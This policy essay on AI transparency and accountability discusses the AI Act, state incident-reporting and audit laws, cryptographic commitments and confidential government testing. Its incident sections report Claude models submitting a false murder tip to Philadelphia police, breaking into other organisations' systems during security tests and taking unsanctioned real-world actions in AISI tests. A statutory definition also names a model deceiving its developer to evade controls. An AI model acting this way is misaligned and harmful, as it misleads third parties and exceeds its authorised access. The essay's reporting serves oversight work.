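An organisation may also disclose information to look responsible. In Bovens's terms, it displays accountability as a virtue without submitting to it as a mechanism. Busuioc and colleagues fear that the EU's public database of high-risk systems could make questionable uses of AI seem legitimate, because registering a system is easier than defending its purpose. One way to tell the difference is to check whether the organisation has to respond to objections, since a company that publishes a report but has no duty to answer questions about it gives up very little control.

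These are good reasons not to accept disclosure as a substitute for a rule on conduct, but weaker reasons to oppose disclosure itself, because enforcing a ban on biased tools also requires finding out which tools are biased.

### The defence of disclosure

Busuioc and colleagues reply that calling transparency "inadequate" has helped to make secrecy respectable, and they include Ananny and Crawford among the writers responsible. Their argument depends on a distinction between disclosure, in which outsiders see the original records, and communication, in which an organisation describes them. The European Central Bank, for example, resisted giving access to raw information and argued that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it, which left the bank in control of both the records and their description.

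In AI policy, the argument starts with critics' observation that few people can understand a large model by looking inside it, which leads policymakers to ask for explanations instead of access. The provider usually produces the explanation, often with a separate method that only approximates the model. It also has an interest in what people learn, and if no outsider can check the explanation against the model, the provider can choose a convenient one. The model then stays secret, and the secrecy looks reasonable because everyone has received an explanation.

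Busuioc and colleagues found this pattern in the European Commission's original 2021 draft of the AI Act. A provider could meet its duties to deployers with instructions and performance statistics that revealed little about how the system worked. Authorities could obtain training data and, when needed, source code, but confidentiality rules restricted what they could share. Journalists, academics and campaigners often raise the alarm, and can read source code on behalf of the many people who cannot, but they would have little to examine. For example, journalists and scientists have partly reconstructed COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending, but without access to the model they still cannot settle whether it is biased.

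The final Act answers some of these objections, because people can now complain to the authorities and will have a right to an explanation of some decisions, though it still binds the authorities to confidentiality. It is less certain that scholars' doubts about transparency led the draft to prefer explanation. Busuioc and colleagues show that the two are consistent, but not that one caused the other, and they also identify another cause, the Act's use of a structure borrowed from product safety law. Ananny and Crawford do not recommend secrecy either. They suggest that if even people with full access cannot explain a system's failures, we should ask whether anyone should build it at all.

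Wan and colleagues, who compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, treat transparency as a precondition of accountability. Accountability does require information, since no forum can judge conduct it knows nothing about, but that information may not have to come from the company. The applicant who exposed iTutorGroup produced her own evidence by applying twice with different birth dates. Under strict liability, which American law applies to unusually dangerous activities such as storing explosives near pedestrians, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it was not at fault, so the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The victim must still know that she was harmed and who caused it, and an opaque AI system often hides this.

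A third defence is that the failures come from badly designed disclosure. In the subtitle of a review, Bubb says that the best architecture of disclosure "remains TBD" (to be determined), whereas Ben-Shahar says that disclosure cannot be fixed. American credit law offers some evidence for the defence. Under rules that implement a 1974 law, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific principal reasons, which must be factors it actually considered. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

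O'Shaughnessy quotes an officer at one lender as saying that disclosure rules make developers ask whether they would be comfortable telling the world what their model relies on. The rules may also have led lenders to prefer interpretable models for important decisions. Disclosure can therefore improve a company's conduct before any customer reads the notice, an effect that critics overlook when they complain that notices go unread. But the evidence for this is testimony rather than measurement, and other analysts say that the notices rarely help consumers act.

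The defence also has a weakness, because its supporters can blame any failed disclosure on bad design. To make the defence testable, they need to say in advance who should act on a disclosure and how, and then check whether those people did so.

### Choosing transparency by its purpose

O'Shaughnessy treats transparency and explanation as two of many tools for achieving accountability, and advises policymakers to state the audience and goal of each requirement. His five case studies show how much these audiences and goals can differ.

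| Policy use | Example | Who receives the information | What they are meant to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific explanations | US rules on refused credit | The refused customer | Correct errors, improve her credit |
| Guidance on internal governance | US Federal Reserve guidance for banks | Independent reviewers inside the bank | Challenge a model before it causes losses |
| Rules for a closely regulated industry | Colorado's insurance law | The insurance regulator | Detect unfair discrimination |
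| Support for lawsuits | The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022, since withdrawn | A person seeking compensation, through a court | Prove fault and its link to the harm |
| Broad openness | Idaho's law on pretrial tools | Defence lawyers, researchers and campaigners | Test the tools and expose problems |

These readers need different documents. A refused customer can use four short reasons but not a validation report, while a bank's reviewers need the report because no single test can establish that a model is sound. The bank guidance also aims to give reviewers enough independence and influence to change a model. The proposed liability directive would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that its fault had caused the harm unless it proved otherwise. An imperfect explanation of an opaque model could then have helped a claimant more, because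 she would not have needed to prove every link between the fault and the harm herself.

Tailored disclosure fits the evidence better than maximising disclosure does, and the fraud example follows the same logic. But O'Shaughnessy chose his cases to illustrate a range of policies and mostly could not measure the policies' results, so the cases do not prove that tailored disclosure works better. Several findings would count against tailoring.

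One possible argument against giving each audience only the information it supposedly needs is that the most useful readers are usually people nobody planned for. For example, the news organisation ProPublica drew policymakers' attention to bias in COMPAS after obtaining scores through a public records request. If most important discoveries happen this way, such a policy will prevent many of them.

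Choosing what to disclose by purpose would also be harder to defend if organisations regularly used "purpose" as an excuse to disclose less. The OECD's "where feasible and useful" and UNESCO's "appropriate" level already leave room for this when the discloser decides what qualifies. The approach would also lose much of its appeal if regulators acted on confidential information no more often than the public acts on published information. New York's enforcement department overlooked most of the problems in published audits, so there is little reason to assume that a regulator will do better with confidential documents.

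These risks are a reason to publish by default anything that is hard to misuse, such as error rates for different groups, the purpose of a system and the name of the person responsible for it. Access can then be limited to particular audiences only when information could expose somebody's data or help people evade a legitimate check. An organisation that wants to keep such information secret should have to persuade someone independent that the danger is real.

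## Confidential disclosure, audits and incident reports as routes to accountability

An organisation may have to show information to someone with the power to act on it, even if it keeps that information from the public. A tax inspector, for example, sees accounts that a company's competitors do not. AI law now includes several similar arrangements.

| Route | Who sees the information | Who checks it | Possible sanction |
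|---|---|---|---|
| Technical files and logs under the AI Act | National authorities, on request | The authority, if it asks | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Model reports under the EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office | The AI Office, sometimes after outside evaluators | Fines at the same level |
| Incident reports in three US states | A state agency | The agency | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
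| Independent audits in Illinois | The auditor; the public sees a redacted report | The auditor | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Reports by employees | Authorities or senior managers | Whoever receives them | Depends on what they reveal |
| Lawsuits | The court and the parties | The judge, with experts | Compensation |
| Cryptographic proofs | Everyone sees the proof, but not the rule behind it | Anyone with suitable software | None without another law |

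### Files and logs for authorities

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write a technical file before selling the system. For the CV-screening tool, the file would have to cover the tool's design, its training data and its signed test reports, including any measurements of possible discrimination. A developer would find it much harder to justify omitting the 70% figure for applicants with career gaps from this file than from its instructions to employers, where it might argue that the figure is not required.

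Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically while it runs. If the logs include each score and the version of the tool that produced it, an authority can check whether a rejected candidate's score was typical of people with similar careers.

Authorities can ask for the file, the logs and the training data. They can also obtain source code if they need it and other checks have been insufficient. Article 78 requires them to protect trade secrets and to request only what is strictly necessary. If a candidate complains, the investigator can therefore read the file, but the candidate has no right to see it.

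Providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance, and nobody has to read the technical file unless an authority asks for it, so a poor file could go unnoticed for years. The provider must keep the file for ten years, but must keep the logs for only six months unless another law requires longer. If a candidate rejected in January complained in September, the authority could still find out how the developer had tested the tool, but the record of her score might have been deleted.

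Like the other high-risk rules, these duties do not apply to hiring tools until December 2027.

### Model reports to the AI Office

Reporting is stricter for the most capable general-purpose models. The 2025 code of practice has a chapter on safety and security for models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. A company that signs the chapter sends the AI Office a report on each such model by the time it releases the model, without waiting for a request. A company with good reason for a delay can send an interim report and complete the report within 15 working days.

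The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. It must include test results and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection prevents the company from showing only its best examples. The report must also include any reports by outside evaluators. The public gets a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

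The AI Office can also question signatories in person. At a meeting in July 2026, according to Uuk, it discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which would let a company consider releasing a riskier model if competitors had already released unsafe ones. The office said companies could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable evidence. The public could rarely challenge a company's use of these clauses, because it could not see the company's evidence.

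### What companies must report after an incident

A file describes what a company expected to happen. Incident reports cover what did happen, and several laws set deadlines for them.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National authority |
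| EU code, for models with systemic risk | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

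The three states share a narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the Californian law, sets out in four parts:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. The risk must be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
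3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The laws apply only to "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If a developer discovered a critical safety incident in January 2027, New York would require a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days. All three states require a warning to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

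With a short deadline, the authorities learn of an incident while they can still limit the damage, but the developer will know less about the cause. The states therefore ask for only a short, plain statement and let the developer amend it later.

The penalties are less strict than the deadlines. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but it fines only those with revenue above $500 million for failing to do so. A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. California's maximum fine is also $1 million, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. A California Assembly analysis called the state's approach "very light-touch".

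### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an exercise that required it to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a case, although it had none.

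The police learned of the false tip on 7 October, when Anthropic notified them, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The police called the 81-day delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

No reporting duty seems to have covered the case. Only one of the three state laws, California's, was in force, and the tip does not fit any part of its definition. Nobody died or was injured, and Claude misled the police rather than its developer. It is also unclear whether Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, passed the threshold for a frontier model. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems and incidents in the EU. The EU code covers some models regardless of their use, but the tip went straight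 to spam and caused none of the harms the code lists.

If Claude had named a neighbour of the victim and officers had wrongly held him for two days, California's definition would still not have applied, because detention is not a bodily injury. The EU's definition includes breaches of fundamental-rights law, so it might cover a similar arrest in Europe if the other conditions were met.

The case became public because Anthropic chose to disclose it. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the call to the police, described four kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had notified every government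 agency involved and briefed the White House.

The disclosure had consequences even without a legal duty. Anthropic said it was changing its training, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company had cut off live web access for internal evaluations. But Anthropic alone decided when to tell the police, how serious the case was and what to change. The police could criticise the company, but no reporting law let them penalise the delay.

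A better-fitting duty would require a developer that discovers its model has misused an organisation's systems to tell that organisation within 72 hours. This would shorten only the delay between discovery and reporting. If a developer took 70 days to notice a false tip and 11 more to report it, the rule would save eight days. The time to discovery would still depend on how carefully the developer looked, and a deadline that starts on discovery gives it no reason to look harder.

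Incidents are difficult to find at this scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents in July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, its staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

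Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, because it had to prepare a complete set of records for an outside party. This is a good argument for outside review. Even these break-ins would probably not count as critical safety incidents in California unless they caused injury or enormous damage. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits them better.

### Independent audits in Illinois

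Illinois will be the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to verification and compares it with the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms. New York also considered requiring audits, but legislators dropped them from the final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

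The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to commission an audit every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, the developer can make the auditor read the unredacted versions on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

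The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer must also describe and justify the redactions, as far as it can without revealing what they protect.

It is less clear how much of the audit report the state itself can read. The developer must send the Attorney General a redacted copy and, on request, give access to the report "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to hold some. If the Attorney General can insist on seeing the full report, the audit gives a real accountability forum the information it needs. Otherwise, only the company and an auditor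 with no power to impose a fine will know everything in the report.

The audit mainly tests whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. If one developer promises ten safety tests before each release and carries out nine, while another promises two and carries out both, an auditor would record a departure only at the more careful company. This gives developers a reason to promise less, although critics can at least compare the promises in the published frameworks.

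Failing to follow a framework is itself a violation, so the audit can give the Attorney General evidence for a case. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), only the Attorney General can bring a case, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### How good AI audits are

There is no evidence yet on the Illinois audits, and New York City's experience with hiring tools is discouraging. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people with inside knowledge of the city's audit system. Auditors struggled to get the data they needed from employers and software companies, and people disagreed about who qualified as an auditor. Illinois addresses part of this by guaranteeing auditors access and requiring experience with frontier AI safety.

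Developers still choose their own auditors. A developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else the next year, so auditors have a reason to be lenient even if their fees do not depend on the result.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this system for a randomly selected group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

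Measuring smoke is simpler than judging whether a company manages catastrophic risk well, so the effect on AI audits could be smaller. Rechecking an AI audit may also produce only another judgement, rather than showing that the first was wrong, as remeasuring smoke can. But the incentive is the same, and Illinois could assign auditors itself without publishing any more information. It may have few to assign at first, since MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that the 2028 start leaves roughly a year and a half to build up the expertise.

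### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

An auditor has to be trusted with secrets, but Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, describe how an organisation could prove that it fixed a secret rule in advance and applied the same one to everybody, without showing the rule to anyone. They call this property "procedural regularity".

In 2011 the US State Department had to cancel the results of its green card lottery because a programming error had favoured people who applied in the first two days. Publishing the program would not have proved that officials used it for the draw, or that they had not run it repeatedly until they liked the winners.

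The solution starts with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before it makes any decisions, the organisation combines its rule with a long random number r and calculates a short digital fingerprint:

c = H(rule, r).

It publishes c. The function H is easy to calculate, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from c or find a different rule that gives the same c. Without the random number, a candidate could guess the rule by calculating the fingerprints for "reject below 50", "reject below 51" and so on until one matched.

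A zero-knowledge proof then connects the secret rule to each decision. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a woman can prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour. He hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. He becomes convinced that they differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

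An employer could similarly give each candidate a proof that her score came from applying the rule inside c to her data. Two candidates who received proofs for the same c would know they were scored by the same rule, without learning what the rule was.

The proof does not show that the rule is fair. A tool that takes ten points from everyone with a career gap would pass. The proof also does not show that the data were correct, although a candidate could check her own. A court or regulator still has to deal with unfair rules, and the commitment helps with this too. The employer can give the judge the rule and r, from which the judge recalculates c. If the result matches, the employer has not replaced the rule with a more defensible one since the complaint.

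Proving something about a decision takes much more computation than making the decision, so proofs suit a points table better than a large language model. Developers can commit to a model of any size, because calculating the cryptographic fingerprint of even a huge model takes little computation. An authority could therefore require developers to commit to each version of a hiring tool today and leave the more difficult proofs for later.

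### Employees who speak up and people who sue

All these routes depend on the organisation handing over the right records, and its employees are often the first to know when it hasn't. EU whistle-blower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. California protects certain employees of frontier developers, who can sue if their employer retaliates, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York's final law has no such protection.

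An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the employee monthly updates on the investigation.

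This protection would probably not have covered an employee who noticed the false murder tip, because the tip was neither a catastrophic risk nor a violation. Other employment laws might protect her, but she would need a lawyer to find out. A broader rule could protect good-faith reports of any harm to outsiders.

Lawsuits can force unwilling companies to disclose information. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and the judge can protect any trade secrets it contains. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

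This discourages secrecy, but only for some kinds of harm. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or personal data files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software could claim under the directive. A job candidate rejected because of a career gap would have to rely on anti-discrimination law, and the Philadelphia police would have no damage to claim for.

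### Who checks the confidential channel

The main objection to confidential routes is that the public cannot tell whether they work. All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests. If California received ten alarming reports and filed them unread, residents would not know. A regulator could also be too friendly with the companies it oversees, or too busy, to act on the reports.

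In the US, secrecy can extend to the framework for testing models before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

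Developers are accountable to the government under this system because it can examine their models and stop a release. Outsiders cannot check whether the government applies the same standard to every company, or whether a model that passed deserved to. A company with good political connections could get an easier test, and there would be no public record of it.

Confidential testing can still lead to public disclosure. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute published a report about this on 4 August. The report was embarrassing for the institute too, because it had deliberately left internet access on. This was its normal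 practice, which it has since changed.

Defenders of confidential channels reply that regulators can publish summaries and must answer to courts and legislatures. The state laws require annual reports of anonymised, combined information about incidents, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. California's Attorney General must also publish anonymised information about employees' reports.

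These summaries may contain little information. Only a few companies build frontier models, so even modest detail might identify one, which gives the agency a reason to publish less. If the companies reported four incidents in a year, a state could announce "four incidents, all involving cyberattacks", and readers would not know whether one company was responsible for all of them.

Courts are better at correcting a regulator that does too much than one that does too little. A company ordered to withdraw a model can challenge the order, but when a regulator ignores a serious report, the people at risk usually don't know there is anything to challenge. Neither New York nor Illinois lets them sue the developer under these laws. Legislators can hold hearings, but under the state laws they see individual incident reports only if the agency or, in California and Illinois, the Attorney General chooses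 to pass them on.

The case for confidential disclosure is most convincing when someone independent can inspect the regulator's files. New York's Comptroller did this for the city's hiring law and found failures that neither job candidates nor the city council could easily have discovered. A state could give its auditor the same access to incident reports. It could also publish how many reports it received, how long it took to read them and how often it acted, none of which would reveal a trade secret or help an attacker.
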